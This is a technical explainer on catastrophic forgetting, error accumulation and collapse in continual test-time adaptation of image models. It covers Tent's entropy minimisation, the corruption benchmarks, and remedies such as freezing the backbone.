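# Catastrophic forgetting in continual test-time adaptation, and freezing the backbone as a remedy

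## Adapting a deployed model to a changing stream without labels

Continual test-time adaptation aims to keep a deployed machine-learning model accurate by updating it on the data it receives, even as those data diverge from what it was trained on. The incoming data are unlabeled and their distribution keeps changing. The model has no access to its original training data and receives no signal when the distribution changes. Many small updates, each based on the model's own predictions, can leave it less accurate than it was at deployment. One proposed remedy is to freeze the pretrained network and train only small parts added to it.

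Driving is the usual example. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, recorded street scenes in 50 cities and published 5,000 images with a label (road, car, person and so on) on nearly every pixel. They left out heavy rain and snow, which they thought needed separate datasets. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, later built such a dataset from 4,006 images of Swiss roads in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, using the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. Networks trained on clear-weather images performed much worse on these images.

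Labelling images from the new conditions would help, but an ACDC image took 3.3 hours to annotate on average, which is too long for a car that has just driven into fog. The car does have a steady supply of unlabelled foggy images, and *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) argues that these are worth using because the same weather usually lasts for many frames in a row.

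### One batch at a time

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, set out the problem in the form that most later work follows. It starts from a source model, meaning the pretrained network as it stood before deployment, with weights θ₀. At step t a batch of unlabelled inputs x_t arrives. The model, with its current weights θ_t, makes a prediction for every input in the batch, and those predictions are final. It then computes a loss L from the same batch and takes a gradient step of size α:

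θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α ∇L(x_t; θ_t)

The model first uses the updated weights on the next batch, so an update cannot improve the predictions for the batch that prompted it and helps only if later batches resemble that one. Methods are usually scored by their online error, the error rate of the predictions made as each batch arrives.

The model has no labels, so L has to come from its own outputs, and without source data it cannot rehearse what it used to know. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) explains that a supplier may withhold the source data for bandwidth, privacy or profit, and that reprocessing it on the device may take too much computation. The model is also not told when conditions change, for example from fog to night. The change can be gradual, as at dusk, or sudden, as with the glare at the end of a tunnel. In the strict version of the setting, the weights are never reset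 to θ₀, so each update builds on all the earlier ones.

Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, that some published methods depart from these rules by keeping a little source data. Comparisons between methods should take that into account. The survey also notes that most of the literature deals with covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the set of classes and the rule linking inputs to correct answers stay the same. For example, a car in fog looks different but is still a car.

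### Learning from one's own predictions

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score z_c for each class c. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy minimisation updates the model to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. With three classes and natural logarithms, entropy is highest, at 1.10, when all three classes are equally probable. It is 0.90 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.11 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

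Tent minimises the entropy of a model's predictions, which makes them more confident but not necessarily more accurate. As evidence for the method, Wang and colleagues showed that on corrupted images, lower-entropy predictions were wrong less often and heavier corruption came with higher entropy. This correlation holds across many images, but a confident prediction on any one image can still be wrong. The paper also notes that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the most probable class. To guard against this, Tent optimises over whole batches and updates only parameters that all the images share.

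Pseudo-labelling is a cruder version of the same idea. The model treats its most probable class as the correct label and trains on it with the usual supervised loss, −log p for that class. Many methods do this only when the probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose a foggy image of a truck gets 0.6 for car, 0.3 for truck and 0.1 for bus. Training on that image alone pushes the model further towards car under either scheme, because neither loss depends on the true class.

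### Statistics and affine parameters

Much of the field's early work adjusts the batch-normalisation layers found in many image networks. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced them to speed up training. In an image network such a layer handles each channel (the map of responses to one learned feature) separately. It first standardises the channel's values x, then rescales them:

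x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, called the normalisation statistics, and ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable. The affine parameters γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns by gradient descent. During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from the current batch. After training, it uses fixed values estimated from the training data, because Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output for an image to depend only on that image.

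Those fixed values no longer match the data when the weather changes. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clear images, and fog lowers these to 0.5 and 0.25. Standardised with the stored statistics, the foggy values have a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, but the later layers were trained on values with zero mean and unit spread. Recomputing μ and σ² from the foggy batch restores both without a gradient step or any change to the learned weights.

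Schneider and colleagues tested the effect of refreshing the statistics alone. For a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, this raised average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 39.2% to 50.7%. However, it makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch. Used alone, the refreshed statistics beat the stored ones only when batches had at least about eight images, so the researchers recommended blending the two for smaller batches. The benefit vanished in networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and the largest of these did slightly worse with refreshed statistics.

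Tent refreshes the normalisation statistics and also trains γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. "Adapting the normalisation layers" can therefore mean refreshing the statistics alone, which involves no learning, or training γ and β as well. The backbone is the pretrained network that turns an input into features and predictions, excluding any parts added for adaptation. A frozen backbone receives no updates to its learned weights after deployment, including γ and β, but its normalisation statistics may still change with every batch, so two systems with frozen backbones can behave differently on the same image.

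Layer normalisation largely removes this ambiguity. The method, introduced in *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016), computes the mean and variance over all the units in a layer for a single input, in the same way during training and use. It works with a batch of one and stores no statistics that could become outdated. It still has a learned scale and shift, which an adaptation method can train. Many recent vision models are transformers, which mostly use layer normalisation, so updating batch statistics does little for them.

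### The standard tests

Most results come from datasets of artificially damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
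- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each comes at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for small images in 10 and 100 classes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed their corruption benchmark to test networks on corruptions they had never seen, and asked researchers not to train on it. Test-time adaptation does train on it, though without the labels. Schneider and colleagues defended this by arguing that a deployed system often encounters the same corruption repeatedly. That seems right for a camera with a dirty lens, but it means that scores with and without adaptation measure different abilities.

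For the continual version, Wang and colleagues fed a source model the 15 corruptions one after another at severity 5, without resetting it. They added a driving test in which they ran a Cityscapes-trained network on ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images in turn, repeating the sequence ten times. The driving test is scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the number of correctly labelled pixels in each class by the sum of that number, the false positives and the false negatives, then averages the results over the classes. The last column of the table gives the source model's score without adaptation.

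| Test | Source model | Stream | Unadapted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | WideResNet-28 | 15 corruptions, 10,000 images each | 43.5% error |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNeXt-29 | 15 corruptions, 10,000 images each | 46.4% error |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 15 corruptions, 5,000 images each, in ten different orders | 82.4% error |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | SegFormer-B5 | 4 conditions, 400 images each, ten rounds | 56.7% mIoU |

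The source model's performance varies widely around these averages. On CIFAR-10-C it gets 72.9% of images wrong under impulse noise but only 9.3% under changed brightness, so adaptation can reduce error far more under impulse noise, with little left to gain under changed brightness. In the driving test, the unadapted mIoU is 69.1% in fog and 40.3% at night. The source model never changes, so it scores the same in the tenth round as in the first and provides a fixed baseline for measuring any decline in an adapting model.

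In SegFormer, a transformer with a single batch-normalisation layer, refreshing that layer's statistics on one image at a time lowered the mean score from 56.7% to 52.0%.

These streams are short. A pass through CIFAR-10-C is 150,000 images, or 750 updates at the usual batch size of 200. A camera running at 30 frames a second, as ACDC's does, would capture that many images in 83 minutes of driving. Maharana and colleagues point out that the corruptions arrive in a fixed order with sharp boundaries, always at the highest severity, whereas real shifts often overlap and may change how common each class is. Consecutive frames from a real camera also tend to show the same objects, and a batch made up mostly of cars gives a poor estimate of how fog affects images in general.

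### What ordinary continual learning takes for granted

Catastrophic forgetting predates test-time adaptation. Researchers first described it in the late 1980s, according to *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large language models, which adds that forgetting in these models now tends to be gradual rather than abrupt. In the classic case, a network learns one task, then a second, and can no longer do the first. The field of continual learning tries to prevent this. *A continual learning survey* (2019) states the goal as adding new tasks or domains without a significant drop in performance on the old ones. The setting closest to continual test-time adaptation is domain-incremental learning, in which, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) explains, the network may not be told which domain an example comes from.

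In ordinary continual learning, the learner normally has correct labels for each new task. It can often go through the data several times, store old examples and mix them into later training, and it often knows when one task ends and the next begins. Maharana and colleagues compare this setting with test-time adaptation point by point, and their survey's most useful observation is that forgetting affects different knowledge in each. A continual learner forgets an earlier task in a training series that is still under way, whereas test-time adaptation only makes corrections to a model that did its important learning before deployment. These updates can damage the source model's general competence, which its makers had already checked.

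Unlike a continual learner, which must update to learn its second task, a deployed model that is never updated keeps the accuracy of θ₀. Every adaptation method should therefore be compared with making no updates. This baseline can be hard to beat, even under easier conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues tested established adaptation methods on ACDC offline, with access to the labelled Cityscapes images. The unadapted network, an older one than SegFormer, scored 38.0% mIoU. One method raised that to 45.7%, but three others lowered it to about 33%.

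Without adaptation, the source model gets 43.5% of CIFAR-10-C wrong. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, refreshing the batch statistics alone cut that error to 20.4% and left the learned weights unchanged. Researchers disagree about how to go further, and about whether the pretrained network should change at all. Wang and colleagues restricted Tent to updating the affine parameters, partly because the weights are the only record of the source data once those data are gone, and altering them could make the model diverge from its training. CoTTA, which was introduced with the continual setting, updates every weight and repeatedly resets a few of them to θ₀. Other methods freeze the backbone and train adapters (small added modules) or prompts (trainable values added to the input).

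## Forgetting, error accumulation and collapse are different failures

Forgetting happens when an adapting model loses accuracy it had at deployment. Error accumulation happens when it gets steadily worse under conditions that recur, and collapse happens when it becomes less accurate than a copy that never adapted. Researchers often use these terms loosely. A remedy for one failure may not fix the others, so anyone who claims that freezing the backbone helps should name the failure it prevents.

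### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when adaptation makes a model lose accuracy it once had. Maharana and colleagues say this can affect both the source model's knowledge and what the model learned about earlier target conditions. They note that most methods try to protect the source model's knowledge.

Researchers usually measure forgetting of the source domain with clean error, the adapted model's error rate on uncorrupted source test data. If C₀ is the clean error before adaptation and C_k is the clean error after the k-th condition in the stream, forgetting is C_k − C₀, in percentage points. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) measures this once, at the end of the stream, and calls the drop in source accuracy the forget rate. On CORe50, a set of object images, Tent improved accuracy in every target domain but lost a little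 on the source.

A single before-and-after comparison cannot show when accuracy was lost. *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2023) instead measures accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images after each of the 15 corruptions. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) reported a similar series for a WideResNet-40 in *AcTTA*. With Tent running without resets, clean error was 26.7% after the first corruption, 33.7% after the tenth and 48.4% after the last. When they updated only the batch statistics and left the learned weights unchanged, clean error stayed between 27.4% and 28.0%.

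For earlier target conditions, Iftee, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *SloMo-Fast*, define a forgetting ratio. Let a_{i,j} be the accuracy on condition j once the model has finished adapting to condition i. The forgetting of condition j at step k is the best earlier accuracy minus the current one, and the ratio averages this over all the earlier conditions:

f_{k,j} = max_{l<k} a_{l,j} − a_{k,j}

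F_k = (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j=1}^{k−1} f_{k,j}

The printed formula starts the maximum at l = 1, which for most conditions is before the model has adapted to them. Starting at l = j makes more sense. As an invented example, suppose a model adapts to fog, then night, then rain. Its accuracy in fog is 72% after fog, 70% after night and 63% after rain. Its accuracy at night is 64% after night and 61% after rain. The losses are 9 and 3 points, so F₃, their average, is 6.

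Despite its name, this is an average drop in percentage points. It also leaves out the unadapted model's accuracy. If the source model scored 75% in fog before any update, the real loss there is 12 points, but F₃ is still 6. A method whose accuracy falls only in the first few updates and then stays low would score close to zero.

### Error accumulation

Error accumulation occurs when a model updates on wrong pseudo-labels, which makes its later pseudo-labels worse. Researchers rarely trace this process directly and instead look for its symptom, a rise in online error when the same conditions return.

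In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) designed a stream to measure error accumulation. They repeat the same set of conditions, 20 times in the main experiments, and compare the error on each visit with the error on earlier ones. If E_v(c) is the online error on visit v to condition c, the accumulated error is E_v(c) − E₁(c). The condition is the same on both visits, so its difficulty cancels out. A single pass through 15 corruptions doesn't allow this comparison, since a high error on the last one may only mean that JPEG compression is hard for the network.

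On a version of CIFAR-10-C in which neighbouring images tend to share a class, the error of RoTTA, an adaptation method, rose from 24.6% on the first visit to 70.3% on the twentieth. Another method, ROID, had 72.7% error on both visits. By this measure ROID accumulated no error, but it was far worse than the source model, which had 43.5% error, throughout.

Online error in fog can rise between visits because the model has accumulated errors, or because it forgot fog while adapting to night and must relearn it. How the error changes during each visit helps tell the two apart. A model that has only forgotten should start with high error and return to its old level, whereas one that has accumulated errors should end each visit with higher error than the last.

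Published experiments do not always distinguish forgetting from error accumulation. *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that its method's error fell in each of three rounds of five corruptions, and treats this as evidence that the method mitigates catastrophic forgetting. The same passage suggests error accumulation as a possible cause of a weaker result on the brightness corruption. Falling online error is good evidence against error accumulation, but it does not show whether the model lost accuracy on clean images. *Beyond Entropy* (2023) tests for the two problems separately, using repeated rounds of ACDC to detect error accumulation and a test on Cityscapes, the source dataset, after each round to detect forgetting. Tent's performance deteriorated on both datasets.

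### Two definitions of collapse

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, say that a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same pretrained model without adaptation. Hoang and colleagues look at the predictions instead. In their definition, a model collapses when there is a set of classes S that still occurs in the stream but that the model stops predicting:

Pr(Y_t ∈ S) > 0, while Pr(Ŷ_t ∈ S) → 0

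Here Y_t is the true class and Ŷ_t is the predicted class. After 20 visits, RoTTA labelled almost every animal as a deer and vehicles in general as airplanes.

A model can meet either definition of collapse without meeting the other. ROID, steady at 72.7% error, had collapsed by Press and colleagues' definition, but Hoang and colleagues describe it as stable and say that it failed to adapt. A model that stops predicting 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has collapsed by Hoang and colleagues' definition, but those classes make up only 1% of the images in a balanced stream, so the model could easily remain more accurate than the source model.

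Comparing an adapted model with its unadapted version shows whether adaptation helped, but it makes the threshold for collapse depend on the network. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, built a method called EATA from Tent by skipping uncertain and repetitive images and penalising changes to important weights. Press and colleagues tested EATA on a long stream of blended corruptions. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.3% to 35.4%, which counts as a success, but lowered a vision transformer's from 42.0% to 38.5%, which counts as collapse even though its final accuracy was higher than the ResNet-50's.

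Whether adaptation appears to help also depends on which part of the stream the error is averaged over. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, Tent's mean online error was 40.9%, compared with 46.7% for the unadapted model. But Tent was worse than no adaptation on motion blur, better on snow, worse on brightness, much better on contrast and far worse on JPEG compression (57.3% against 42.4%). Press and colleagues built their stream so that the unadapted model's accuracy stays roughly constant, which removes most of these swings.

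Hoang and colleagues add that a collapsed model cannot recover and that the only remedy is to reset every parameter to θ₀. This is plausible for a class the model no longer predicts, because self-training then supplies no examples of that class. It does not hold if collapse means performing worse than the unadapted model, since Tent fell below that model and rose back above it several times.

### A worked example

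The accuracies below are invented. Two adapting models start from the same source model and run on a stream that alternates between fog and night. The fog rows give accuracy on predictions made as the images arrive. The clean rows give the accuracy of a copy of each model that makes no updates during the test.

| Invented accuracy (%) | Source model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, at deployment | 90 | 90 | 90 |
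| Fog, first visit | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Fog, third visit | 60 | 73 | 63 |
| Fog, fifth visit | 60 | 76 | 52 |
| Clean images, after the fifth visit | 90 | 75 | 87 |
| Fog, first visit after a reset to θ₀ | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Model A forgets, losing 15 points of clean accuracy, while its fog accuracy improves on every visit. Model B keeps nearly all its clean accuracy but accumulates errors in fog. By the third visit, its fog accuracy has fallen 7 points but is still higher than the source model's. By the fifth, it has fallen 18 points and is lower than the source model's, which Press and colleagues call collapse.

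These figures don't show whether Model B has also stopped predicting some classes. With ten equally common classes, it could reach 52% accuracy by getting about half of every class right, or by never predicting four classes and getting 87% of the other six right.

A reset restores the 18 points of accuracy that Model B lost in fog. It also restores Model A's clean accuracy, but lowers its accuracy in fog by 6 points. The two models would have scored the same on a test that included fog only once.

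### How the test changes the verdict

A model with batch normalisation can be tested on clean images using either its stored normalisation statistics or fresh ones computed from those images. If the stored statistics were updated on foggy images, the model can appear to have forgotten even though its learned weights haven't changed. Fresh statistics remove that effect, but they can change clean error themselves, so the fair baseline is the unadapted weights, also tested with fresh statistics. The flat line of 27.4% to 28.0% in Kim and colleagues' experiment is the closest to this baseline. Tent also normalises with batch statistics, so its rise to 48.4% most likely comes from its changes to the affine parameters.

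It also matters whether the model keeps learning during the clean test. Niu and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to a corruption, then measured its accuracy on the original ImageNet validation images while the method kept updating the model. Their reference figure came from the source model with Tent running. This suits a system that never stops adapting, because it shows how well the model performs when clean images return. But it is too lenient as a measure of what the weights have lost, since the model may relearn some of it over thousands of clean images. If the evaluator then carries the updated weights into the next corruption, the clean images become part of the stream, and each test adapts the model to clean data again.

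Niu and colleagues ran their test both with the model reset before each new corruption and with no resets. Tent lost much more clean accuracy without resets, and even more when the corruption was heavier. A paper that resets the model between corruptions will therefore report less forgetting for the same method.

The starting point for the comparison can reverse a result. In Kim and colleagues' series, CoTTA's clean error was 34.3% after the first corruption and 34.1% after the last, so it forgot nothing if the comparison starts at the first check. But its error at that check was already almost seven points higher than with refreshed statistics alone.

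### Does accuracy on source data matter?

Niu and colleagues argue that losing source accuracy matters, because real test data mix source-like and shifted images and a usable method has to handle both. They note that earlier work on adapting with test data alone did not consider source accuracy. Kim and colleagues want forgetting to become a primary diagnostic, since conditions can drift back towards the source. Their argument is hard to dispute for a car driving through patches of fog.

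Researchers mostly imply the opposite view through how they score their methods. Press and colleagues, for instance, use only accuracy on the stream. Model A would be the right choice for a camera fixed in a dusty mine, which may never record a clean image again. Even if clean images do return, an operator who has kept θ₀ could switch back to it, so nothing is permanently lost.

It is difficult to know when to use the source model, but EATA already assumes that this can partly be done. Its penalty needs a small set of unlabelled source-like images (2,000 in the main experiments), which Niu and colleagues propose to collect with an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the training data. A detector good enough for that could perhaps also send clean images to the source model. Keeping the source model alongside the adapted one would need little extra memory with a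 method like Tent, which changes few parameters.

How much forgetting is tolerable depends on the mix of images. By the fifth time it encounters fog, the hypothetical Model A is 16 points better than the source model in fog and 15 points worse on clean images. If the stream contains only foggy and clean images, and all mistakes are equally serious, Model A beats the source model as long as clean images make up less than about 52% of the total.

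Retaining source accuracy may also require only a small loss of accuracy on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, with a reset before each corruption, EATA averaged 52.2% error with its penalty and 51.9% without it, and the penalty kept clean accuracy close to its original level. Press and colleagues found that the penalty reduced accuracy more, by two points, when they ran the corruptions in sequence without resets, though on longer streams the version with the penalty did much better.

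Clean error is also worth tracking because it may give early warning, even for the camera in the mine. After three corruptions in Kim and colleagues' experiment, Tent's clean error was already 2.7 points worse than that of refreshed statistics alone. Its online error on the third corruption was still 6 points better, so someone looking only at online error would have concluded that Tent was working well. From the eleventh corruption onwards, Tent was worse on every condition. This is one method on one dataset, and drifting weights could produce both trends without either causing the other.

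## How self-training updates pull a model away from its starting point

Tent trains only the affine parameters, in small steps, but it still lost much of its clean accuracy after 15 corruptions in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Its loss has no term that depends on θ₀, so nothing pulls the model back once it has moved.

### Tent's update

Before the stream starts, Tent collects the scale γ and shift β of every channel in every normalisation layer, fixes all the other weights and discards the stored normalisation statistics. It then repeats the same four steps for each batch:

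1. Run the batch through the network, computing each normalisation layer's mean and variance from that batch.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Average the entropy of those predictions and compute its gradient with respect to every γ and β.
4. Move each γ and β a small step against its gradient:

γ ← γ − α ∂H/∂γ

β ← β − α ∂H/∂β

Wang and colleagues' diagram of Tent and the survey by Maharana and colleagues both show these updates with a plus sign, which would raise the entropy, but the text of both papers describes minimising it.

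Tent used a learning rate α of 0.00025 and batches of 64 images on ImageNet, and a rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 on the smaller datasets. It keeps updating for as long as images arrive. β shifts a channel's responses by the same amount for every image, and γ scales them by the same factor, so a step that sharpens predictions in fog also changes how the network processes the clear images that come later.

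### The push on each class

The softmax ties the classes together, so raising the score z_k raises p_k and lowers every other probability:

∂p_c/∂z_k = p_c(1[c = k] − p_k)

Here 1[c = k] equals 1 when c is class k and 0 otherwise. Applying the chain rule to the entropy gives

∂H/∂z_k = −Σ_c (log p_c + 1) p_c (1[c = k] − p_k) = −p_k(log p_k + H)

The "+ 1" terms cancel because the probabilities sum to one. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it changes z_k in proportion to p_k(log p_k + H). This raises z_k for any class with a probability above e^(−H) and lowers it for any class with a probability below that. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) writes the same gradient as −Σ_l p_k p_l log(p_k/p_l), a sum of comparisons between class k and each other class l.

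In the foggy truck example, the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to car, 0.3 to truck and 0.1 to bus. The entropy H is about 0.90, so the threshold e^(−H) is about 0.41, and only car exceeds it. The push on car is 0.6 × (−0.51 + 0.90) = +0.23. The table compares this with the push from a pseudo-label and from the correct label.

| Update | Car | Truck | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | +0.23 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
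| Training on the pseudo-label "car" | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Training on the true label "truck" | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 |

The top class gains whether or not it is right. *CAMA* (2026) proves that, for any prediction, a descent step on the scores widens the gap between the top class and every less probable one. A close runner-up can also gain: with probabilities of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, the scores of the first two classes both rise, but the first rises three times as much.

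These figures describe how one image pushes on its own scores. Tent can change the scores only through γ and β, so the effect on any one image's scores also depends on the rest of the batch.

How strongly entropy minimization pushes the model depends on how confident the prediction is. With two classes, the push is strongest when the more probable class has a probability of about 82%, and at 99% it is only a fifth as strong. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) calls this weakening at high confidence "reward collapse" and tries to correct it by giving high-certainty images more influence, which makes sense as long as confident predictions are mostly right.

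Entropy can also fall without any answers changing. Doubling all three scores for the truck image turns the probabilities into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 and cuts the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59, but the answer is still car. *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that inflating the scores does not help with that image and interferes with the others in the batch. Training models only to enlarge their scores reduced every model's accuracy to zero.

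### A constant answer also minimises the loss

Tent's loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is zero whenever the model assigns probability 1 to one class, even if that class is wrong. A network that labels every image "car" with probability 1 therefore minimises the loss.

Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that the gradient vanishes when all classes are equally probable and when one class is certain. Their printed formula omits the effect of each score on the other classes' probabilities, but the full gradient above is also zero in both cases. Equal probabilities are a maximum of entropy, so if one class becomes even slightly more probable, gradient descent moves the model further from equality. Certainty is a minimum, so gradient descent does not move the model away from it.

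Tent updates parameters shared across a batch, which prevents the network from sharpening its prediction for each image separately. The network can still learn to predict the same class for every image, because shifting a few shared channels can favour that class across the whole batch.

Whether the updates concentrate predictions on one class depends largely on the mix of predictions. Each image contributes an update that raises the probability of its own leading class, and the shared parameters change according to the sum of these contributions. In the extreme case where every image in a batch has the same leading class, *CAMA* shows that the average probability of that class is at least e^(−L), where L is the batch's average entropy. This lower bound is 41% when L is 0.90 and 90% when L is 0.11, so lowering the loss further can only concentrate the predictions.

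Batches rarely start out so lopsided, but a change in conditions skews predictions toward one class. In *SaTeen*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure this skew as the share of images assigned to the most frequently predicted class, and find that it is already high when an unadapted network is given corrupted images. They prove, under certain assumptions, that once this share is large enough, the average entropy step raises that class's probability. When they used Tent to adapt a ResNet-50 to one corruption at a time, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 48.2% on pixelated images but fell from 33.6% to 3.7% on foggy ones. As models collapsed in fog, they assigned images from many other classes to a single label.

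*Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) studies models that sort pixels into object and background. If most pixels are background, their gradients can dominate a shared update, but the outcome also depends on how strongly each pixel's prediction responds to changes in the parameters. On ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images, entropy minimisation through the layer-normalisation parameters lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.486 to 0.427, on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy minimisation through trainable prompts lowered it to 0.006. On a less imbalanced dataset, the layer-normalisation updates helped.

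The accuracy of the starting model matters too. Wang and colleagues report one clear failure of Tent, on a network trained on handwritten digits and then applied to photographed house numbers. Its error rate rose from 71.3% before adaptation to 79.8% after.

A method that adapts faster can also look better until it collapses. Han and colleagues ran a vision transformer through the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. Pseudo-labelling had lower error than Tent on each of the first nine, then 93.8% error on fog and at least 98.5% on every later corruption. Tent did not collapse in this comparison and averaged 51.0% error, against 55.8% without adaptation. In another run in the paper, Tent collapsed at the third corruption. The researchers explain that entropy minimisation stays accurate on such streams by using a low learning rate, which limits how much it can adapt. The two Tent runs probably used different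 learning rates.

### Collapse in a model with two Gaussians

Hoang and colleagues studied the feedback between wrong labels and drift in a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. The data are single numbers from two classes, each with a normal distribution. Class 0 has mean μ₀ and makes up a share p₀ of the stream, and class 1 has mean μ₁ and share p₁. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class and assigns each number to the class under which it is more likely. Its estimates start out correct.

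At each step it labels a batch, then moves its estimate for class y towards the average of the numbers it has just labelled y. With an update rate r,

μ̂_y ← (1 − r) μ̂_y + r · (average of the numbers labelled y)

To imitate the bad pseudo-labels of a difficult stream, Hoang and colleagues flip some correct class-1 labels to 0. They track ε, the share of numbers labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. (They call it the false negative rate, a term that normally means the share of class 1 labelled 0.) If d is the distance from the estimated mean of class 0 to the true mean of class 1, their main theorem bounds how it changes:

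d_t − d_{t−1} ≤ r p₀ (|μ₀ − μ₁| − d_{t−1}/(1 − ε_t))

The right-hand side is negative, and the estimate for class 0 must drift towards class 1, whenever

ε_t > 1 − d_{t−1}/|μ₀ − μ₁|

At the start the two distances are equal, so any errors are enough to guarantee drift. The required error rate then rises, and once the estimate has covered a tenth of the distance between the classes, the theorem guarantees further drift only if ε exceeds 10%. A constant error rate would therefore not guarantee collapse. Collapse needs a rising error rate, which the drift itself produces. As the estimate for class 0 moves, the boundary between the classes moves too, and more of class 1 falls on the wrong side. Eventually the classifier labels everything 0, ε equals p₁, and the estimate for class 0 describes the whole dataset, with mean p₀μ₀ + p₁μ₁.

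Hoang and colleagues checked this by simulation, using 6,000 numbers in batches of ten. The classes were equally common, with means of 0 and 2, each with a variance of 1, and r was 0.05. Flipping 10% of the correct class-1 labels at each step produced the predicted collapse, which for these values gives the class-0 estimate a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate.

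That second run shows a limit of the theorem. Even with perfect estimates, the boundary lies at 1 and 16% of class 1 falls below it, so ε is about 0.16 from the first step and the inequality predicts drift. The drift doesn't occur, because the mislabelled numbers lie close to the boundary. The average of all the numbers labelled 0 is about −0.17, slightly further from class 1 than the true mean. Random flips add numbers from the middle of class 1, which moves that average to about +0.02. The theorem seems to assume that mislabelled examples are typical members of their true class, and those are the errors that cause drift.

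The update rate r multiplies the whole right-hand side of the bound, so a smaller r slows the drift without reversing it. The distance between the classes also matters. Similarly, in real networks on CIFAR-10-C, the classes most likely to merge were those that already had similar features in the source model.

### Which gradients do the harm

A deployed system has no labels for computing ε, so methods need another way to recognise harmful updates. Researchers suspected early on that large, noisy gradients were harmful. The SAR method, which *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes and extends, uses only low-entropy images. It also minimises the worst entropy within a small distance of the current weights, so that entropy stays low if the weights change slightly. This removes many bad updates but keeps those from confident mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' fog test, SAR's accuracy was 5.2%, hardly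 better than Tent's.

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) instead attributes collapse to imbalanced predictions. When conditions shift, the feature clusters of different classes move and some partly merge, but the classifier's boundaries stay fixed. The classifier then assigns images from neighbouring classes to one class, and entropy minimisation reinforces this imbalance. The proposed remedy weights the loss so that each predicted class contributes equally, however many images it has. *CLIPTTA* (2025) replaces entropy minimisation with a loss that compares images within a batch. The gradient of this loss shrinks as one class comes to dominate the predictions, whereas Tent's gradient keeps reinforcing that class.

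Balancing the predictions can also cause errors, because the real classes are not always equally common. A car's camera on a motorway, for example, records mostly cars. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* tries to avoid the usual assumption of equally common classes by estimating the balance of predictions during adaptation.

Han and colleagues focus on how abruptly entropy falls. Their method hides growing portions of each image, starting with the patches most likely to contain the object. It trains the model to make similar predictions for all these versions, with lower entropy when more of the object is visible. This gradually brings predictions on partly hidden images closer to those on whole images. In the ImageNet-C test, the method reduced the average error to 39.2%, with no collapse.

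Two more recent papers, both covered in Maharana and colleagues' survey, examine the directions of the gradients. *Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation via Online Learning in Tracked Low-Dimensional Subspace* (2025) attributes collapse to images that the model misclassifies with high confidence. It reports that correctly classified images produce similar gradients, which lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace, while the gradients of confident mistakes scatter widely. The method keeps only the part of each gradient that lies inside that subspace, replacing the gradient g with UUᵀg, where the columns of the matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

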